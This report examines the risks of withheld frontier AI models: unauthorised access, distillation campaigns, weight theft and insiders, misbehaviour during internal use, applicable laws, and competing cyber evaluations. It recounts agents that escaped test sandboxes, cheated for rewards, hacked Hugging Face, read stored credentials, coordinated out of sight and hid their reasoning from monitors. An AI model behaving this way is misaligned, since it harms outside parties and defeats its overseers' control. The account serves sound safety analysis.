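Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. On 22 April it told PYMNTS that it had found no evidence of activity beyond its vendors or of any effect on its own systems (*Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*). It does not appear to have published its findings since, so outsiders still don't know when the access ended, how many people had it, or whether anyone else used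 the same route.

The group apparently did little harm. It had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), and it described its motive as curiosity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, lists no malicious hacking with a Mythos model. This is only modest reassurance, because Anthropic can report only the misuse it noticed. The company's wording in April suggests that it learned of this group from a journalist, two weeks after the group got in.

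David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. A capable intelligence service could have tried the same thing, and Anthropic's announcement would have given it a reason to. But Lindner had no direct evidence, and nobody has made any public since. The incident shows that getting in was easy for someone with a contractor's help, but it reveals little about who else did.

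### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Companies legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can also distill a company's model by opening many accounts, sending large numbers of prompts and collecting the answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese labs allegedly distilled Claude. Some prompts asked for good answers that a lab could train on directly. Others had Claude produce tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a score for each attempt. DeepSeek also had Claude score attempts and write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. A single prompt of this kind looks harmless, but Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because variations of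 the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Because Anthropic bars Chinese companies, the labs used services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the service opened another.

Anthropic disclosed larger campaigns later in the year. In June it told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). In September it gave new figures, some in a news report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd and others in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

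| Lab | When | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | disclosed in February 2026 | over 150,000 | about 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together |
| Moonshot AI | disclosed in February 2026 | over 3.4 million | see above |
| MiniMax | disclosed in February 2026 | over 13 million | see above |
| Alibaba | April to June 2026 | nearly 29 million | 25,000 |
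| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | over 3,500 |
| Moonshot AI | disclosed in September 2026 | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures should not be added together. Accounts averaged about 1,200 exchanges each in the first period and 43,000 in the second. The operators may have moved to bigger accounts, or Anthropic may have changed how it counted.

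Anthropic says Moonshot also silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in that ten-day period and presented the answers as its Kimi model's. If so, Moonshot's customers were unknowingly sending their data to an American company.

China's commerce ministry said that American officials' claims of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a common technique and the complaint an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic has an interest in the dispute, since it competes with these labs and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, and outsiders can't inspect its logs.

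However, Anthropic gave fairly specific grounds for its accusations. It said that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted the company's product plans. The American government backs the general charge. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA jointly warned of such campaigns and described them as central to Chinese companies' AI strategy, according to *China-based AI Firms Distilling U.S. AI Companies* (gHale, 2026). *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported that the agencies accused six firms of targeting GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude. Large-scale copying therefore probably took place. How much it improved the Chinese models is much less clear, because a count of exchanges doesn't measure what a model learned from them.

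Mythos itself seems to have escaped distillation. The Next Web reports that all seven labs in the September report had targeted generally available models. Anthropic mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos class, and since anyone can buy Fable, that was presumably the target. Withholding a model helps because labs that copy models want the best one they can reach, and a withheld model is harder to reach. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, for example, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

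Price would not have stopped them. If 16 million answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would have cost about $2 million at Mythos Preview's April price and $640,000 at Mythos 5.2's current price. Vetting is a better barrier, because a security firm with 75 approved users would attract attention if it sent millions of repetitive requests.

But copiers may not need the withheld model. Mythos Preview's hacking ability grew out of general skill in coding and reasoning, which the February campaigns targeted in public models. A lab that copies these skills well may get some of the hacking ability too, even if it never asks for an exploit. In its June letter, Anthropic similarly warned that distillation would help China reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview. Withholding a model doesn't prevent this as long as the developer sells another model that is nearly as good.

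### Security levels for the weights

Someone who copies a model's weights can run it without a classifier and train it not to refuse requests. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, mostly at the American research organisation RAND, is the standard work on preventing such theft. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
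|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs | one person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets | one person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

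The report identifies 38 distinct ways an attacker could try to steal a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company that co-wrote the report. They range from exploiting a software flaw to bribing an employee or entering a building. A developer has to defend against every method its likely attackers could use. Strong encryption is little use if an engineer keeps an unencrypted copy on a laptop. Researchers' laptops and other hardware still sometimes held weights, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

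Level 5 is still largely an aspiration. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first attempt to write down what a data centre would need to reach it. The standard is meant to protect against attackers with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public.

The table's descriptions of attackers also predate Mythos. Anthropic said in its September report that AI has closed much of the gap between state hackers and individuals, and described lone criminals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If so, level 3 may now be needed to stop a gang that level 2 would have stopped in 2024. The developer faces this problem most directly, because the model it is withholding is the tool that would help a thief most.

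### What the companies say about their own security

None of the three companies appears to have said publicly which level it meets, and no independent reviewer seems to have published a rating.

Anthropic gave the clearest indication in May 2025, when it tightened security for its strongest model at the time. It said it was defending against criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not against states or sophisticated insiders. This is roughly level 3 without the hardest insider cases. Its security may have improved since then, and it told the Financial Times in November 2026 that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring to address insider risk.

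In its 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind recommended level 2 on RAND's scale for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks. It presented this as advice for the whole industry and did not claim to meet the level itself. Level 2 is meant to stop one professional working for a few weeks. That seems low for a model like Mythos Preview, because a model that finds thousands of zero-days would be worth far more effort to steal.

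The most detailed outside account, AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), draws on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said that staff had warned leaders and the board about security lapses since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see the technical details of projects they didn't work on. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it.

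OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work separately under strict controls, and that the shared store does not contain the weights. But the employees' complaints were mostly about know-how, which RAND argues in a follow-up report is much harder to contain than weights. A company can keep weights in a few guarded places, but the techniques for making a model are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Someone who takes the techniques still needs time and a great deal of computing power to train a model, but can skip much of the trial and error.

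### Insiders

Employees can take secrets without breaking in. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese companies. The files were about the chips and software Google uses to train AI.

The charges in the more recent OpenAI case are still only allegations. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked there since July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI determined that the device had been there for about two days. According to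 a court filing reported by AsiaOne, Alfozan had used an AI tool for employees to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. Neither he nor Ding is accused of taking the weights of a finished model. Both had ordinary engineering jobs and presumably took what those jobs gave them access to.

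Companies also have to guard against risks from applicants and staff. Before it listed its shares in November, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure its staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community to watch for risks among its own staff, and that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. OpenAI has also put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building where the company develops its most advanced models.

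Turnstiles protect conversations more than weights. Three other measures do more for the weights themselves.

The simplest way to protect a withheld model from theft or leaks is to give fewer people access to its weights. Someone who only uses the model for coding can send it requests, as a customer would. But researchers who study its internal workings need the weights, and so do many of the engineers who train it and keep it running.

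A second measure is to require two people to approve any access, which Anthropic said in 2025 it was doing. A thief must then recruit or deceive a colleague. The main drawback is waiting for approval, which adds up when a team runs many experiments a day. An approver who gets fifty requests in a morning may also stop reading them.

The third is to limit how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, for a total of 1,000 gigabytes. If those computers can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs at least 100 days to copy the weights, even if no legitimate traffic uses up part of the limit. The model's answers are tiny by comparison. At about four bytes per token, 10 gigabytes a day is enough for 2.5 billion tokens.

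A withheld model is easier to protect with a limit on outgoing data. A limit that is ample for a few dozen partners would be far too low for a popular public model, so the developer of a withheld model can set a tighter one. A thief also has less ordinary traffic to hide in. The limit is inconvenient for researchers, who often need to move large files between computers.

These burdens explain why companies under pressure postpone security work. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". In August, according to AsiaOne, OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. That is a serious commitment, but it would have been less disruptive if OpenAI had acted on its employees' warnings earlier.

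### What each added partner risks

Lindner told Fortune that the intrusion "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos Preview. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of letting in an outsider, by carelessness or on purpose. The chance of any unauthorised use in a year is then about 1 percent with 100 people, 39 percent with 5,000, and 86 percent with 20,000.

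The odds of unauthorised use depend on how careful the partners and their contractors are, but a developer with thousands of users should expect some and try to catch it quickly. Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, recommends giving contractors only the access they need, hosting preview models at addresses nobody can guess, and logging use closely enough to spot odd behaviour. The first two would probably have hindered the Discord group, and the third might have helped detect it sooner. Anthropic now requires users to replace their access keys every seven days, which also limits how long a stolen key works.

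An extra partner adds much less to the risk of losing the weights, because partners normally never receive them. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI gave this as its reason for giving outsiders access over the internet. If an employee at a partner bank sells a password, the buyer can use the model but doesn't get its weights. The buyer might then use the model to try to hack its developer, but would still have to get through the developer's defences.

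Partners who do receive the weights can leak them. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who had applied for them, and within about a week someone had put a copy on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer leaked the weights of a model made by the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak. Cloud companies such as Amazon, which runs Claude for its own customers, are therefore the most important partners for keeping weights safe. Each one adds data centres and staff that need to be as secure as the developer's own.

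## What can go wrong while the model is used inside the company

A withheld model can cause harm even if nobody steals it, because its developer usually keeps using it. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing some of its models, they broke into another company's servers. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion.

### Why the model stays in use

A developer's best model is just as useful to the developer even if customers can't buy it. Staff use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. OpenAI assigned another famous mathematical problem to 10,000 agents, which are copies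 of a model that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves.

Developers also have to run a model to find out how dangerous it is, and they often remove safeguards to do so. When OpenAI (2026) first described the July tests, it said it had switched off the classifiers that block hacking in its public products to measure the most its models could do. With the classifiers on, the results would mostly have shown how well the classifiers worked. The company therefore runs its riskiest experiment before it knows how capable the model is.

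A model may also be less safe inside the company than outside it for other reasons. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's current rules, lists three that OpenAI gives: a model in development hasn't finished its safety training and reviews, researchers sometimes run far larger groups of agents than customers do, and no one individually checks the huge number of actions taken during training. An employee's model may also be able to read the company's internal messages and work on its source code, which a customer's model can't.

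Using a model to build its successor carries a risk that develops more slowly. If the model writes some of the training code, or scores the new model's attempts at a task, its mistakes can lead to flaws in the new model's behavior that are harder to find than an ordinary bug.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. They got out and guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might have the solutions. They then spent several days breaking into its systems to look for them.

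Two models took part in the intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size, and the research model was responsible for most of it. The research model wasn't a withheld model, since OpenAI had built it for experiments and hadn't planned to release it. But OpenAI ran it the way a developer runs a model it has decided to withhold.

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what the agents had done. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with a contractor for the safety group Redwood Research. They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files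 on an unauthorised message board. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour partly to training, in which some agents had earned rewards by cheating. The difficulty of the tasks also contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also rarely gave up. Most already had the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed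 the test would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not.

Many news reports described the models as having gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, object that this shifts the blame from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They argue that the models did what they were told to do, which was find complex routes through computer systems. They are right about who was responsible, but the agents' written reasoning doesn't quite fit the rest of their account. Some agents wrote that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised and then carried on, while others refused to take part.

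People at OpenAI also missed several chances to intervene. In late May, one team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July, OpenAI repaired the affected systems and restarted its tests without understanding how far the agents had been cooperating. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July.

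OpenAI later estimated that the monitoring system it was running by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. In a separate test, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The estimate benefits from hindsight, but both results suggest that the company already had protections that would have helped and hadn't applied them to its own tests. Some protections had to stay off because the tests couldn't measure a model's hacking ability if it refused to hack. A monitor that alerts a person doesn't interfere with that measurement, so there was much less reason to leave it out.

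After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release.

### The September pause

In a smaller case that OpenAI described in July, a long-running model uploaded its work to GitHub, a code-sharing website, although its sandbox should have blocked outside access. The model found a way out after an hour, whereas earlier models had given up. A sandbox that has contained earlier models for years may therefore fail with the next one, even if nobody has changed it.

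Over the summer, OpenAI had already stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be rated "Critical" for hacking ability, as GPT-6 Cyber later was.

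A similar, smaller incident occurred on 20 September, when an agent practising search tasks gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers.

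This was a large improvement on the spring, when no one acted on signs of trouble for weeks. The human decision was now the slow step. In August OpenAI had said that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Either this alert didn't count as one of the most severe, or the rule didn't work as intended.

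### What OpenAI changed

On 18 November, OpenAI set out its current rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They divide a model's life into three stages and require a safety review before it moves from one to the next.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | in isolated systems, for training and tests | isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | in employees' daily work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | training to behave as intended, classifiers, monitoring |
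| External deployment | with customers | training to behave as intended, classifiers, investigation of misuse afterwards |

OpenAI now trains its most capable models without an internet connection, as *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported in October. Three barriers separate the models from the internet, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to get through them. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the training job stops automatically, which would have saved most of the two and a half hours in September.

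**A central halt.** OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a single system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. Once somebody decides to stop a job, the output ends within 35 seconds. The delay exists because computers keep a job's permission to run for a short time before checking it again, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. The system cuts off the output itself, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the program forgot to include a stop button. If the system breaks down, the models stop too.

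Before employees can use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI reviews it by testing whether it tries to get around security limits and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. One test replays past programming sessions to see how the new model would have behaved. The model then runs with the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public version, and monitors cover all its work. The review is probably the most important change for a withheld model, because employees might otherwise use it for months without anyone formally deciding that it was safe enough.

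OpenAI also wants developers to document why a training run is safe before they continue it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, bases this on the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use to show that a system is safe. OpenAI calls this a goal it is working towards and acknowledges that AI is still too unpredictable for the same rigour.

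All these decisions remain within OpenAI. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. The rules also rely heavily on monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Mills reports that some of the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written cover stories. OpenAI tests for this, but monitors become less useful as models get better at concealing what they are doing.

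### Keep it inside, stop, or fix it

More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told Mills of Axios about a dispute inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. OpenAI had already decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

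Some people in the dispute would keep future models inside the companies. Others want to stop training new ones, because nobody has found a reliable way to control the most advanced models. A third group thinks the problem can be solved and that the companies could then release the models. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people could trick them, and that many current safety methods would then stop working. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first.

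Keeping a model internal reduces some risks, because criminals can't send it requests and fewer people can make mistakes with it. But the July intrusion happened without a malicious customer, and OpenAI's plan never to release the research model didn't protect Hugging Face. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements, which it said could slow releases.

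Stopping training would keep the company from building new models that could break into systems, but existing models would stay in use, and a company that stopped alone would still face whatever its competitors built. Solving the problem before release is the most attractive option, but it depends on research that hasn't succeeded yet. A company that chooses it still needs rules for what its staff may do with the model in the meantime.

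The companies could also sell narrow products built on a model they keep in-house, an option mentioned in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026). Anthropic's code-scanning product already works roughly this way. Customers would get some of the benefit, but the full model would still run where only its developer could monitor it.

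Using such a model only internally would give a few companies abilities that nobody outside could inspect. When a company releases a model, thousands of researchers, customers and critics look for its faults. An internal model gets only the tests its owner chooses to run, and the owner may gain a great deal from using it, for example in research or in competition with firms that have nothing comparable. Outsiders may not even know that the model exists. They learned about OpenAI's research model because it had broken into another company. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said afterwards that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company benefits from openness, but the METR investigation supports him, since it gave the public a much better idea of how many agents had taken part. But METR depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI,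 independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything.

### Legal duties for unreleased models

Woodward and Rogoyski complain that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models and too little to how companies use and contain them. This fairly describes most AI law, but California's is a partial exception.

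California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. These summaries aren't public. The developer must also publish a report on each new model, but only when it makes the model available to others, so a model that never leaves the company doesn't need one.

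Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the July intrusion would count, because nobody was hurt and it happened during a test, though the test was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks.

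New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and its requirements are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act is weaker on this point because its duties for general-purpose models apply mainly to models placed on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before then. A model used only inside the company can therefore fall largely outside the Act, unless that use is essential to a product or service the company sells, or affects people's rights. Developers that follow the Act's voluntary Code of Practice are also expected to assess serious risks while developing models they intend to sell in Europe. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to explain how it meets both the Californian and the European requirements.

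None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before using a model internally, or to let an independent inspector examine it first. OpenAI's own framework, which the company can rewrite, is stricter in one respect because it requires safeguards during development for any model rated Critical, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Older laws may matter more once an internal model has harmed someone outside the company. Breaking into a computer can have legal consequences even if the software involved was never on sale. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

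## How soon others reach the same capability

Withholding a model looks pointless if other companies are about to build one just as capable. Attackers only have to wait for the next model, and law-abiding users go without a useful tool in the meantime. Zachary Lipton objected along these lines when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and two students put a full-size copy online about six months later.

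The argument that withholding a model is futile holds only if a rival soon matches the model and attackers can use the rival's version. If the rival restricts its model too, attackers gain nothing from it, however good it is. The intended use also matters. Commey points out that withholding delays only people who have no adequate substitute, and that a model good enough to find flaws may not be good enough to break into a network by itself.

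"Rediscovery" can mean that someone independently finds a single flaw that defenders are keeping secret until they fix it, so the defenders lose that one secret. It can also mean that someone builds a model with the same abilities and can use it to search for every remaining flaw. Researchers measured how often people rediscover single flaws long before Mythos Preview existed, but the evidence on rediscovering a whole capability is only a few months old.

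### How often two people find the same flaw

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, examined whether and when the flaws behind about 200 zero-day exploits became public. A private research group had collected the exploits over 14 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and published about 6 percent of the flaws in such a secret collection. The average flaw went almost seven years before becoming public.

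Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris got a much higher figure in *Taking Stock* (2017). They studied more than 4,300 reported flaws in software such as Firefox, Chrome and Android. Developers mark a report as a duplicate when someone else has already reported the same flaw, so the researchers could count the duplicates. Between 15 and 20 percent of the flaws had at least two independent finders within a year.

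The two studies looked at different flaws. The RAND study used flaws found by skilled professionals who kept what they found, presumably including many that were hard to spot. Ablon and Bogart could also detect a collision only if the second finder made the flaw public, so a flaw that a foreign spy agency found and kept quiet about still counted as secret. Herr and his colleagues studied popular products whose makers mostly pay for reports of flaws, which draws many people with similar tools to the same code. The true collision rate for a given flaw therefore depends on how hard it is to find and how many people are looking.

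Both rates are low over a short period. Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April and the release of Mythos 5 on 9 June. Suppose defenders had 1,000 secret flaws at the start and fixed none of them. If others find a fraction r of such flaws each year at a steady pace, the number they find in nine weeks is

1,000 × (1 − (1 − r)^(9/52)).

The last column of this table assumes, purely for illustration, that AI makes people find the same flaws five times as fast.

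| Share others find in a year, before AI | Found in nine weeks | Found in nine weeks at five times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 11 | 52 |
| 15% | 28 | 131 |
| 20% | 38 | 176 |

At the old rates, others would find roughly 10 to 40 of the 1,000 flaws within nine weeks. An attacker may need only one, so this low number doesn't justify delaying repairs. But it is a fairly good argument for withholding the model, because the rest would still be secret, and anyone with access to the model could have searched for all of them.

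Assuming a steady pace may be too optimistic. In the Android data, a second person found about 14 percent of flaws within 60 days, which would be about 140 of the 1,000. Duplicate finds seem to cluster soon after the first, perhaps because a new feature or tool leads many people to examine the same code at once. A new AI model could well have this effect on a large scale.

Project Zero cited the growing chance of such collisions when it shortened its deadlines, but nobody appears to have repeated the 2017 measurements since models became good at finding flaws. The evidence from 2026 is indirect. Epoch AI reports a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it, but if small models can recognise these flaws, a long search with a better model would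 probably find some of them.

A second clue comes from curl, whose developers had reportedly run several AI scanners on its code before Mythos Preview searched it. The new model found only one flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Those tools had apparently already found most of the flaws. A new model would have more to find in a less thoroughly tested library.

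There is also some evidence that criminals, at least, have not been independently finding large numbers of the same flaws as Glasswing's partners. If they had, they would probably have exploited more flaws in the partners' products, but Mosk found no measurable increase up to September. However, they may have found flaws and saved them for later, which his data would not show.

### GPT-5.5, 23 days later

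On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of the institute's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview solved 68.6 percent. These tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

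GPT-5.5 also took over a simulated company network from start to finish in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model before Mythos Preview had completed it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

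OpenAI must have started training GPT-5.5 well before Anthropic's announcement, so it took more than 23 days to catch up, and the two companies were developing similar abilities in parallel. After testing GPT-5.5, AISI suggested, as Anthropic had in April, that hacking skill may come with general progress in coding and reasoning. A company can therefore lose its lead even if no one copies or steals its work.

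In its first evaluation, AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert-level tasks, and some accounts still use that figure. These scores vary with the choice of tasks, the number of runs and the computing budget. Mythos Preview's scores in the two evaluations differ by 4.4 percentage points, more than the 2.8 points between it and GPT-5.5 in the later evaluation, so these results don't show which model is better.

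Anthropic later gave the institute a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that this version completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, called Cooling Tower.

In July the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published results from two further tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The first, ExploitBench, measures how well a model builds exploits. The model receives 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, together with the patch for each. It earns points for each stage it reaches, from triggering the faulty code to being able to run any program on the target. The second, CTF-Archive, consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag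 exercises.

Later that month the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot AI's new Kimi K3, whose weights the company had promised to publish within days, and reported their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had been the strongest open-weight model until then.

| Published in 2026 | Test | Mythos Preview | Other models |
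|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | expert-level tasks | 68.6% | GPT-5.5: 71.4% |
| 30 April | network attack completed | 3 of 10 | GPT-5.5: 2 of 10 |
| May | network attack completed | 6 of 10 (newer version) | GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower completed | 3 of 10 (newer version) | all others: none |
| 8 July | ExploitBench | 57.2% | GPT-5.5: 40.7%; GLM-5.2: 21.4% |
| 8 July | CTF-Archive | 65.6% | GPT-5.5: 70.5%; GLM-5.2: 39.3% |
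| 23 July | ExploitBench | not given | Kimi K3: 32%; GLM-5.2: 24% |
| 23 July | network attack completed | not given | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 |

### Why the tests disagree

GPT-5.5 matched or slightly beat Mythos Preview in some of these results and was far behind in others. Analysts who combined many tests disagreed just as much. *How good is Mythos?*, an essay from May, compared public cyber tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was about three weeks ahead of the general trend and GPT-5.5 about six weeks ahead. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

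This is partly because people were testing two different models under the name Mythos Preview, an early version and the stronger one that Glasswing's partners received in April. The May essay relied on results for the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5. Its author could not have known how much better the April version would do.

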